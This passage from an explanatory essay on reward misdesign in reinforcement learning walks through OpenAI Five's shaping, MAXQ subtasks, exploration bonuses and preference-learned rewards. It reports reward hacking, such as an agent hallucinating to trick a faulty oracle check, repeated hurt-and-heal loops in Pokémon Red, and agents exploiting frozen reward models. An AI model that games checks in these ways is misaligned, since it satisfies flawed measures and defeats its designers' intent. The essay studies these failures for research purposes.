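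Designers of more serious systems miss such problems too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly every one.

### OpenAI Five: many subgoal rewards and a winning team

Shaping that breaks the formula can still produce an excellent agent. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's main building. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the agents' rewards. Winning earned 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, and gaining a unit of gold earned 0.006, so gaining 1,000 gold earned more reward than winning the game.

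In principle, this resembles the lagoon in CoastRunners, because agents earn gold by killing computer-controlled soldiers, and new soldiers keep arriving. The reward for gold wasn't potential-based either, because agents kept it even after they had spent the gold. OpenAI had a good reason to accept the risk, since in an earlier version with one player on each side, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing had learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving at a lower skill level.

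OpenAI adjusted the rewards in several ways. It deducted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, since a kill also brings gold and experience, for which the agents already received a lot. It subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's own, so two teams that collected gold at the same rate would both earn about nothing. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, 1,000 gold was worth only about 1.3 points, while winning was still worth 5. OpenAI did this because heroes become much stronger during a game, and the large rewards at the end would otherwise have outweighed those at the beginning. The scaling also made winning count for more, relative to the other rewards, as the game went on.

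The opponent was probably more important than any of these numbers. OpenAI Five trained by playing against copies of itself, mostly the current version. A team that put off winning to collect gold would give the other side time to win, and a loss would also end its income. The boat in the lagoon had no such pressure, since the other boats couldn't end its supply of targets. Many of the subgoals also made winning more likely. Gold buys better equipment, and an agent can't collect the reward for the same building twice because destroyed buildings stay destroyed.

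These explanations are inferences from how OpenAI set up the game and the training. They suggest that the rewards were safe only against an opponent that punished delay. Against a team that never attacked, the same rewards would probably have favoured collecting gold for a while before finishing the game, much as a large finishing bonus would have made the boat circle first and race later.

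## Subroutines with their own rewards

OpenAI Five used the same policy to earn its subgoal rewards and its reward for winning, so training could balance collecting gold against winning. Hierarchical reinforcement learning instead divides the agent into a top-level policy and subroutines such as "leave the room" or "pick up the passenger". The top-level policy chooses a subroutine, which controls the agent until it ends. Each subroutine learns from its own subgoal reward, so its behavior can be optimal for that reward and still harm the overall task.

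Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) call such a subroutine an *option* in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and describe it as a way of behaving plus a way of stopping. The top level can treat an option as a single action that takes many steps. This is attractive in long tasks, where an ordinary learning algorithm has to pass information about a distant reward backwards one step at a time. Options may reduce a task of several hundred moves to a handful of choices.

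### A taxi made of subroutines

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns how to do each one. The main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four marked locations. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi loses 1 point for every action, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place.

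The programmer defines four subtasks. *Navigate* drives the taxi to a given location. *Get* uses Navigate to reach the passenger, then picks them up. *Put* uses Navigate to reach the destination, then sets the passenger down. *Root* is the whole job and calls Get and Put. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions or other subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward expresses how desirable that ending is. It influences learning but doesn't count towards the taxi's score.

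The taxi's ordinary rewards still apply inside a subtask, so Navigate loses a point per move and learns to take the shortest route. But its return stops when it ends, and whatever happens next is the business of the subtask that called it. If subtask $i$ calls subtask $a$ in state $s$, the value of that choice is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

where $V(a,s)$ is the return from carrying out $a$, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the return from completing $i$ afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square from its passenger, and the destination is seven squares from the passenger. The first move costs 1 and completes Navigate, so there is nothing to add at that level. Completing Get takes one more action, the pickup, which costs 1. Completing Root takes seven moves and a putdown and earns 20, for a net 12. The value of the starting position is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

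This decomposition of value is exact for any policy that fits the hierarchy. Problems arise during learning because each subtask learns to maximise its own return and pseudo-reward, without accounting for the return from completing the tasks above it.

### The nearer door

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal outside a room with two doors, and each step gives a reward of −1. The near door is 3 steps away from the robot and 12 steps from the goal. The far door is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. The top level calls a subroutine, Exit, which ends at either door and gets a pseudo-reward of 0 at both. Exit's return is −3 by the near door and −5 by the far one, so it learns to use the near door. The robot then takes 15 steps to reach the goal instead of 9.

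Nothing has gone wrong inside either part. Exit leaves the room as quickly as possible, and the subroutine for the rest of the journey takes the shortest route from wherever it starts. Dietterich calls such a policy *recursively optimal*, which means that each subroutine is the best for its own reward, given the subroutines below it. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. In this example the hierarchically optimal policy takes 9 steps, and it fits the hierarchy perfectly well, since Exit may use either door. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to the recursively optimal policy, which takes 15. (Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible one, if the programmer's subtasks rule the best one out.)

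The two kinds of optimality can differ in this way when a subtask has more than one possible ending. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they worked with subtasks that ended in a single state. The taxi's Navigate subtask also has just one proper ending, the requested location, so in the basic taxi task the shortest drive is also the best one for the passenger.

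The fix is to set each door's pseudo-reward to its value for the whole task, −12 for the near door and −4 for the far one. Exit's return is then −3 − 12 = −15 through the near door and −5 − 4 = −9 through the far door, so it learns to use the far door. These pseudo-rewards act like the potentials used in reward shaping. In the bicycle example, the designer had to set the potential to zero at the end of the ride because nothing came after it. Here, the whole task continues after Exit ends, so the doors need their true values.

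Only the difference between the two exits matters, but the guess has to be fairly accurate. The true difference is 8. With a guess of 5, a robot that starts 3 steps from the near door and 5 from the far one compares −8 with −5 and correctly takes the far door. But a robot that starts 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one compares −6 with −7 and takes the near door, so its journey takes 13 steps instead of 11.

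Someone who knows the exact values of the exits has already solved the rest of the task, or at least worked out how much reward to expect from it. Dietterich describes an earlier method, by Dean and Lin, that starts by guessing these values, solves the whole hierarchy, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repetition may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In his own experiments, Dietterich used a much cruder scheme that gave 0 to endings that achieved the subgoal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others.

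That worked well on Dietterich's test problems, but he found it easy to define the endings badly. In one example, a robot must get from a left room to a goal in a right room, again with two doors in between. The left room's subtask ends when the robot leaves the room. A programmer might naturally define the right room's subtask the same way, so that it succeeds when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from almost anywhere in the right room, so the robot goes back into the left room. The left room's subroutine then sends it into the right room again, and the loop continues forever, with both subroutines succeeding every time. To fix this, the programmer has to count only the goal as success in the right room. Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks. In a larger maze, his subroutine for getting to the end of a hallway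 would have moved the robot one step back into the intersection it had just left if he had not required it to reach a different one.

### What a self-contained subroutine saves

Designers accept recursive optimality because a subroutine that doesn't depend on the wider task can be reused in many tasks. The taxi learns Navigate once and uses it both to fetch passengers and to deliver them. Navigate doesn't need information about where the passenger is going or whether anyone is in the car, and leaving this out reduces the completion values it has to store from 8,000 to 400. For the whole taxi task, MAXQ stores 632 values, compared with 3,000 for an ordinary learner, but it needs 14,000 if the programmer leaves all the irrelevant information in.

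Reuse also weakens the case for repairing Exit. Suppose someone moves the goal so that it is 4 steps from the near door and 12 from the far door.

| Goal | Pseudo-rewards (near, far) | Exit's return by the near door | Exit's return by the far door | Door used | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original place | 0, 0 | −3 | −5 | Near | 15 |
| Original place | −12, −4 | −15 | −9 | Far | 9 |
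| New place | 0, 0 | −3 | −5 | Near | 7 |
| New place | −12, −4 | −15 | −9 | Far | 17 |

The repaired subroutine does well only while its exit values are up to date. After the goal moves, it does much worse than the version that ignored the goal, even though the room and doors are the same and the goal is easier to reach. The repair for goal blindness has made it rigid. A designer can avoid this by passing the relevant facts to the subroutine as parameters. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes this as a way to regain hierarchical optimality. Exit would then learn a separate policy for each position of the goal, which gives up some of the savings.

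Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of the taxi task, in which the taxi sometimes slipped sideways. After the taxi had picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. Over 100 runs, MAXQ with the irrelevant information removed reached the level of the hierarchically optimal policy after about 40,000 steps on average. An ordinary learner took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but it went on to find the best possible policy. MAXQ could not find that policy because its hierarchy was slow to respond when the passenger changed destination. With the irrelevant information left in, MAXQ learned more slowly than the ordinary learner.

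Much of the benefit therefore depends on finding information that a subroutine can safely ignore, and some tasks have almost none. In the maze with hallways, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than an ordinary learner but stored 52,043 values, more than three times as many.

Ignoring information can also make a subroutine's rewards unpredictable. Dietterich gives the example of a taxi that loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. If the Navigate subroutine ignores the fuel level because it shouldn't affect the route, Navigate can't predict when a move that usually loses 1 point will lose 20. Dietterich splits the reward by hand, so that Navigate receives the penalty for each move and Root, which decides when to refuel, receives the penalty for an empty tank.

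Sometimes, too, a single reward wouldn't suit every part of an agent. For example, an agent might play table tennis and decide which strokes to practise. The part that plays should get more reward for better strokes, but the part that plans practice may need more reward for choosing strokes that the agent still plays badly. Giving the parts different rewards is then good design, as long as both rewards lead to better play.

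### Keeping the task's reward inside the subtask

Many subroutines are blinder to the main goal than Exit, which received the task's ordinary reward until it reached a door. A common kind of subtask replaces that reward with something else, such as a penalty of 1 for every step on the way to a doorway. Sutton, Machado and colleagues propose *reward-respecting subtasks*, which keep the original reward and add a value for the state in which the option stops. This stopping value is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the main task, plus a bonus for reaching a feature that the designer chose as the option's target.

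The bonus is there because an option that used only the estimated value would solve the main task over again and probably add nothing new. But the bonus can bring back the original fault. In the two-door room with correct exit values, any bonus above 6 for the near door would make Exit choose that door again.

The first test used two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room earned 1 point, and each step in a field between the start and the hallway subtracted 1. All other steps scored 0, and the discount factor was 0.99. The best route went around the field and earned a discounted return of about 0.84. An option trained to reach the hallway by the shortest path went straight through the field, while the reward-respecting option, with a bonus weight of 1, went around it.

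Sutton and colleagues then used each option for planning, which here means improving value estimates by calculating with a model of what each action and option does, without moving the agent. The estimated value of the starting square improved much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves alone, and it improved slowest with the shortest-path option. All three methods eventually found the best route. The shortest-path option slowed planning but did no lasting harm because the planner could use single moves instead, whereas the top level in the two-door room had no alternative to Exit.

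With a bonus weight of 100, the reward-respecting option also walked straight through the field. At a discount of 0.99, arriving one step earlier is worth about 1 percent of the bonus. For a bonus of 1, that is 0.01 points, far less than the penalty for a step in the field. For a bonus of 100, it is nearly a full point, about the same as the penalty. A weight of 10 produced an intermediate route and still allowed fast planning. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

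This experiment mostly tested whether an option should count the rewards along the way. When Sutton and colleagues trained the options, the agent's value estimates for the main task were still zero everywhere, so they gave the options no learned information about what lay beyond the hallway. The second fault, ignoring what happens after the option ends, is what made the robot take 6 extra steps in the two-door room.

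A second experiment used four rooms, with moves that went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time. It compared four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, with three rival kinds:

- Shortest-path options again aimed for the hallways and ignored the field of penalties.
- Eigenoptions came from rewards based on the layout of the rooms, which had nothing to do with the task.
- Option-critic options had no subgoals. The algorithm adjusted them directly to increase the reward on the main task.

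Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with single moves alone improved more slowly at first than planning with eigenoptions, but ended slightly ahead of planning with any kind of option. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final lead may mean little, because the scores were estimates and some exceeded the highest value any policy could achieve.

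Option-critic came last even though its options learned only from the task's reward, so using the right reward evidently isn't enough to make an option useful. Sutton and colleagues attribute the result to where the agent learned. It reached the goal reliably but gained accurate knowledge only of the squares it tended to visit, whereas the planner drew squares at random from the whole grid. The agent's options were also rarely distinct from one another. The experiments don't show that reward-respecting options lead to better final behaviour either, because they measured planning speed in small grids.

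### Hierarchies since 2025

Recent systems still give their parts different rewards. *S3* (2026) notes that most reward shaping in hierarchical methods concerns the lower level, whose reward is the negative of its distance to the subgoal. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lower level earns reward for getting close to its subgoal, while the top level learns from the task reward. The designer chooses the lower level's reward, which *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "a free design parameter".

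This arrangement avoids the mistake in the two-door room if the top level can set "leave by the far door" as the subgoal instead of just "leave". The top level learns from the task's reward, so it can discover that the far door leads to a shorter journey. *Hi-Agent* (2025), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, proves that a recursively optimal policy is also the best overall when the best sequence of actions can be divided into valid subtasks. For the robot, "leave by the far door" would have to be one of those subtasks.

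However, a lower level rewarded only for getting close to the hallway will still go through the field of penalties. The top level can prevent this only by setting subgoals that lead around the field. It may need many subgoals, and each one reduces the benefit of having a hierarchy.

A hierarchy can perform poorly because its parts are badly matched, even when their rewards don't conflict. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes robots whose planner and controller are each well trained but fail together, because the planner sets subgoals that the controller can't reach. The remedy is to let the robot attempt the task and train both parts on the successful attempts. Checking whether the lower level reaches its subgoals helps to distinguish a mismatch from a problem with the rewards. If it doesn't reach them, the parts are badly matched. If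 it does and the task still goes badly, the subgoals or their rewards are probably at fault.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much return an agent loses by sticking with a subroutine until it ends. The same behavior held back the taxi when its passenger changed destination. Dietterich had dealt with it by gradually shortening the time before control returned to the top level, until the agent chose afresh after every action, and the taxi then reached the best possible performance. Liu and Jing separate the effect of choosing afresh while acting from the effect of training for it. In their small grid, where every step gives a reward of −1, an agent that sticks to its subroutines in both training and use gets an expected return of −12. Letting the same agent choose afresh at every step raises this to −11, and training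 the top level to choose this way raises it to −8. An agent that trains to choose afresh but then has to stick to its subroutines gets −14.

Choosing afresh wouldn't help the robot in the two-door room, because Exit is the only subroutine it can call there, and Exit would head for the near door every time. Liu and Jing prove that choosing afresh is at least as good as sticking to subroutines if the hierarchy has two levels or its subtasks meet a compatibility condition. They also give a counterexample with more levels, where choosing afresh does worse and the lower subtasks can pursue different rewards from the ones above them.

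Their figures hold the subtasks' rewards fixed, so they don't show how much a badly chosen subgoal reward lowers the return on the main task. One could measure this by training the same hierarchy twice, once with its usual subgoal rewards and once with exit values taken from the main task, and comparing the returns. The difference is 6 points in the two-door room.

Other designers try to choose better rewards from the start. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) derives separate reward functions for the options and the top level from a person's description of how the agent should behave. *HIPIF* (2026), which trains language-model agents to set themselves subgoals, penalises only steps that were clearly mistakes and combines those penalties with the final result. Completing a subgoal earns nothing by itself, so the agent can't build up a score by completing one after another.

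## Exploration bonuses that displace the task

To reward a subgoal, a designer has to know which steps lead towards the main objective. Often nobody does, and the task reward is too sparse for an agent to learn from. A common solution is an *exploration bonus*, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that are new to it. An agent that keeps looking for new situations should eventually come across the task reward as well. Its training reward at step $t$ is then

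$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts.

In a small world, a program can count visits and give a bonus of, for example, $1/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state. Counting fails when the agent observes images, because it rarely receives exactly the same image twice. Many designers therefore measure novelty by *prediction error*. A neural network learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink as the network trains on them.

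Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone, without the game score, in 48 Atari games. The agents outscored a random agent in 70 or 75 percent of the games, depending on how the network processed the images. One likely reason is that people design games so that a curious player makes progress. The bonus is a good proxy for the task in such games, but it gives the agent no reason to stop exploring once it can do the task.

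### A bonus that never runs out

Suppose a goal is 100 moves from the start, and reaching it earns 1 point and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, walking straight there returns $0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$. Next to the start is a television that shows a random picture at every step. No network can predict the next picture, so watching earns a bonus worth 0.02 points (after multiplying by $\beta$) at every step, forever. The return from watching is

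$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.99} = 2$$

The agent earns a higher return by watching television than by walking to the goal. Even if each of the 100 moves to the goal earned the same bonus as watching, the walk would return only 1.64, because reaching the goal ends the bonuses.

*Goal Hijacking*, a blog post about this kind of failure, notes that a designer could in principle make the task reward large enough to outweigh the exploration bonus. Here the task reward would have to exceed 5.4 points if the agent earned no bonus on the walk. But if the goal were 200 moves away, the reward would have to exceed 14.8 points, and a designer who needs an exploration bonus may not know how far away the goal is.

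Now let the bonus fade, so that the $n$th viewing earns $0.02/n$. Watching forever returns only

$$0.02\left(1 + \frac{0.99}{2} + \frac{0.99^2}{3} + \cdots\right) \approx 0.09$$

and the agent does better to walk to the goal. It should still watch a little first, though. Each step of delay costs about 0.0037 points, and each of the first five viewings earns more than that. The best policy is to watch for five steps and then set off.

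### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues put such a television into a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and everything else earned 0. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the agent as "addicted" to the screen, which is a little too strong because some agents overcame the distraction.

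Prediction error can be large for reasons other than novelty. If the outcome is random, the error stays high however often the agent has visited that state. It can also stay high if the network is too simple or lacks the information it needs to predict the outcome.

Burda and colleagues built the maze because they hadn't observed the problem in their game experiments. It appeared in a game the same year, when *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction-error bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. The version tested sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points on average, while an agent with no bonus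 scored 2,497.

### Dancing with skulls

That paper's remedy, *random network distillation*, changes what the network has to predict. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is the second network's error. The first network always gives the same output for the same image, so the second has no random outcome to predict. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for human players.

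But once the agent had collected all the rewards it could obtain reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have stayed high because dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They don't measure how much time the agent spent this way. The bonus probably reduced the agent's score very little, since the agent had already collected the rewards it knew how to get.

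The way the researchers counted the bonuses may also have encouraged the agent to take risks. They kept counting bonuses after "game over", so an agent that died lost only the time it needed to play its way back. They argued that the agent might otherwise become too cautious to explore. They didn't do the same for the game score, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

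The bonus was also too weak in one place. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut even though opening them earns points immediately. It rarely did, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

### Motif: hallucinating the goal

Novelty bonuses reward new situations whether or not they are useful. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tried to judge usefulness with Llama 2, a large language model, in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes some events in short text messages. The model compared pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, and a second network learned a reward from these choices. The messages it rewarded most included "The door opens." An agent trained only on this bonus scored higher in the game than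 one trained on the score itself.

In another task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress. With Motif's bonus added, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts, but it almost never went below the first level.

The agent had found another way to earn the points. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould, and the hallucinations made other monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The program marked the task complete because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle.

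Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, when two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own but produce bad behaviour when combined. There is little evidence here that the task reward leads to acceptable behaviour on its own, because the agent trained on it alone made no progress and so couldn't show whether it would have preferred the oracle or the hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the test for success was faulty, like the test for a stacked Lego block, and the bonus taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit the flaw.

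Two further experiments partly support this explanation. When the researchers counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, agents with the bonus still solved the task, though less often. When they instead reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. The faulty test made the trick possible, but whether an agent learned it depended on small details of the bonus.

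### Pokémon Red: four rewards and no third gym

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which players catch and train creatures, then use them to beat a series of "gym leaders". Forbes and colleagues report that an earlier agent, trained by Peter Whidden, had a natural version of the noisy-television problem because the game's bushes kept changing on screen. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis, Whidden and colleagues measured novelty by map coordinates instead and combined this novelty bonus with three other rewards.

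| Reward | Amount | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle or quest step | Agents often skipped the second gym leader |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new map coordinate | Without it, agents reached no milestones; at ten times the amount, only 4 percent beat the first gym leader |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of health regained, summed over the team | Some agents got hurt and healed repeatedly |
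| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a team total of 22, then 0.125 | Agents did slightly better without it |

The clearest exploit involved the healing reward. Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur fought wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and the Zubat kept draining health from each other, so the battle went on almost endlessly while the agent collected healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre for one more reward. These agents healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 23 for skilled human players, and none reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is. In three other versions of the experiment, agents in at least a fifth of runs fought wild creatures near the starting town and went home to the player's mother to heal.

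The reward increased when an agent gained health but didn't decrease when it lost health, much like the bicycle's reward for riding towards a goal. Removing this reward let 26 percent of the Bulbasaur agents reach Cerulean City. But when Pleines and colleagues removed it from their standard agents, which started with a different creature, the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27 to 7 percent. Without the reward, these agents stopped visiting healing centres, so after a defeat they had to walk back from the starting town.

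Agents with the tenfold navigation reward avoided battles and even menus to save steps for exploring. They still visited fewer places than the standard agent (3,284 compared with 4,275). Each completed event extended the game by 2,048 steps, so avoiding battles probably left them much less time to explore.

Discounting helps explain why such small rewards could dominate the agent's behavior. With the paper's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 3,000 steps away keeps about 0.01 percent of its value. Beating the first gym leader takes longer than that, so at the start of the game its 2 points are worth at most about 0.00024, less than the 0.005 for stepping onto one new coordinate. Agents that could choose their first creature always took Charmander because it was one or two button presses closer than the others, even though it was a poor choice against that leader.

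The researchers aimed to complete roughly the first fifth of the game. Their standard agent beat the first gym leader in 99 percent of games and reached Cerulean City in 85 percent, but it never finished the tasks there. A version with memory finished them in 21 percent of games, compared with all 30 human playthroughs. No agent reached the third gym. A tree blocks the way, and removing it requires finding an item, teaching a move to a suitable creature and using that move from a menu. Pleines and colleagues expect that this would need another reward, which could introduce new exploits.

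### Testing the remedies

Shrinking a bonus each time it is repeated prevents the worst loops. Motif divides its bonus for a message by the cube of the number of times that message has appeared in the current game, so all the repeats together are worth about a fifth of the first occurrence. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing items that their controls didn't allow them to use.

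A fading bonus can still make an agent dawdle. Forbes and colleagues tested a $1/n$ bonus in a small grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the far corner. In one setting, agents learned the task only with the bonus, but they took about 60 steps to complete it because they kept stopping to collect more bonuses, as in the television example. A designer can shrink $\beta$ to zero during training, but the agent then spends part of its training without the bonus's help.

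Forbes and colleagues instead adapted potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, to exploration bonuses. One version cancels each bonus ten steps later, or at the end of the game if that comes sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, it cancels a bonus of 0.02 after ten steps by deducting $0.02/0.99^{10} \approx 0.022$. The agent still gets an early signal that it has found something new, but gains nothing overall by collecting bonuses. Agents trained with this version took about 37 steps and learned in roughly half the training time. Agents trained with another version, which cancelled all the bonuses at the end of the game, failed to learn unless the researchers first adjusted the bonuses by their average.

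A bonus can still mismeasure novelty even if it is later taken back. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) address this by rewarding *improvement* in prediction. A random picture is as hard to predict after training as before, so it earns almost no bonus. They tested this in a simulated car task with an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers. The noise reduced the share of positions and speeds that their agent explored from 77 to 67 percent. The share fell from 46 to 28 percent with random network distillation, and from 91 to 13 percent with one of the prediction-error bonuses from the maze experiment. But several rival methods explored more than theirs without the noise, and the researchers still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

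A more direct approach is to penalise loops. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, found Pokémon Red agents pacing between two tiles to collect a reward for moving. After they added penalties for repeated positions and actions, the share of games with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. They defined a loop by much the same repetitions that they penalised, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks. They don't report whether the penalties made agents better at the game, and they trained agents only on its opening tasks.

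The remaining option is to train the policy that does the task without the bonus. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) trains one policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and uses its experience to train a second policy on the task reward alone. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a similar separation to teams of agents. The second policy gets no reward for watching television, but it depends on the first for its experience, so if the first spends all its time at the television, the second never learns where the goal is. Separation probably wouldn't have prevented the hallucinated oracle either, since that trick earned the full task reward and the second policy could have learned it from the first.

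## Montezuma's Revenge: learned rewards that treat means as ends

People can often recognise good play without being able to write down a reward for it. A designer can therefore learn a reward from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, as OpenAI proposed for its racing boat. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tests this on nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys and traps also used to test exploration bonuses. The agents never received the game score.

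### A reward learned from short clips

The method builds on earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. An annotator watches two clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and picks the one that comes closer to the intended goal. The annotator can also judge the clips equal or impossible to compare, and the researchers discard pairs that can't be compared.

A neural network called the *reward model* learns from these choices. It takes the images on the screen and outputs a number for each step. If its numbers add up to $R_A$ over clip A and $R_B$ over clip B, it predicts that the annotator will choose A with probability

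$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

When the totals are equal, the predicted chance that the annotator chooses A is 50 percent, and when A's total is 1 point higher, it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the annotator's choices as well as possible. The agent then learns to play in the usual way, with the network's numbers as its reward.

Each choice carries little information. A clip worth 11 points beats a clip worth 10 just as a clip worth 100 would, and in a game with sparse rewards most clips earn nothing. Ibarz and colleagues therefore also gave the agent recordings of an expert player, which it learned to imitate before it started practising. In some runs they added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play.

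A full run used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work for one person. The annotator made 500 of them at the start and the rest while the agent practised, always on clips of its recent play. In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had scored higher in the game. In a smaller set of runs, the annotators were contractors, and the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

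Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The agent trained on demonstrations and automatic comparisons averaged about 3,000 points, while a similar agent that received the real score averaged 4,640.

### When the reward model stopped learning

To check how good the reward models were, Ibarz and colleagues took one from a successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although starting with a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the reward predicted by the model rose during training while the game score collapsed.

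The paper links to videos of the agents, and Marklund and colleagues describe two of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and occasionally jumped towards the suspect and missed.

Such loopholes didn't last when the reward model kept learning. Once an agent used a trick often, the annotator saw clips of it and preferred clips of better play, so the model's reward for the trick fell. The game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the model's reward rose, especially if the annotator made mistakes. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and they concluded that continued human feedback during training effectively prevents it in Atari games.

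That conclusion rests mainly on runs in which a program compared the pairs. When contractors compared them instead, the results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, even though new comparisons kept arriving. Random mistakes were part of the reason. The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of the pairs, which hurt performance only slightly in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

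The contractors also wanted something different from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which did not lower the game score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Further feedback can correct only behaviour that the annotator dislikes, so it won't correct the annotator's preference for the wrong thing.

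### Choosing a clip for what it promises

Marklund and colleagues argue that such preferences are normal. People choose between cars partly by how well each will age, and they may choose between clips partly by what is likely to happen next. On this view, people will prefer a clip of the agent near the key to one of it wandering about, although the agent scores no points in either.

Marklund and Van Roy had proposed a formula for such choices in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They assume that a person judges a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward earned during the clip plus the value of the state in which it stops:

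$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

The usual reward model omits the second term, on the assumption that people choose by reward alone. It can therefore fit a preference for a promising clip only by assigning a higher reward to some state in the clip.

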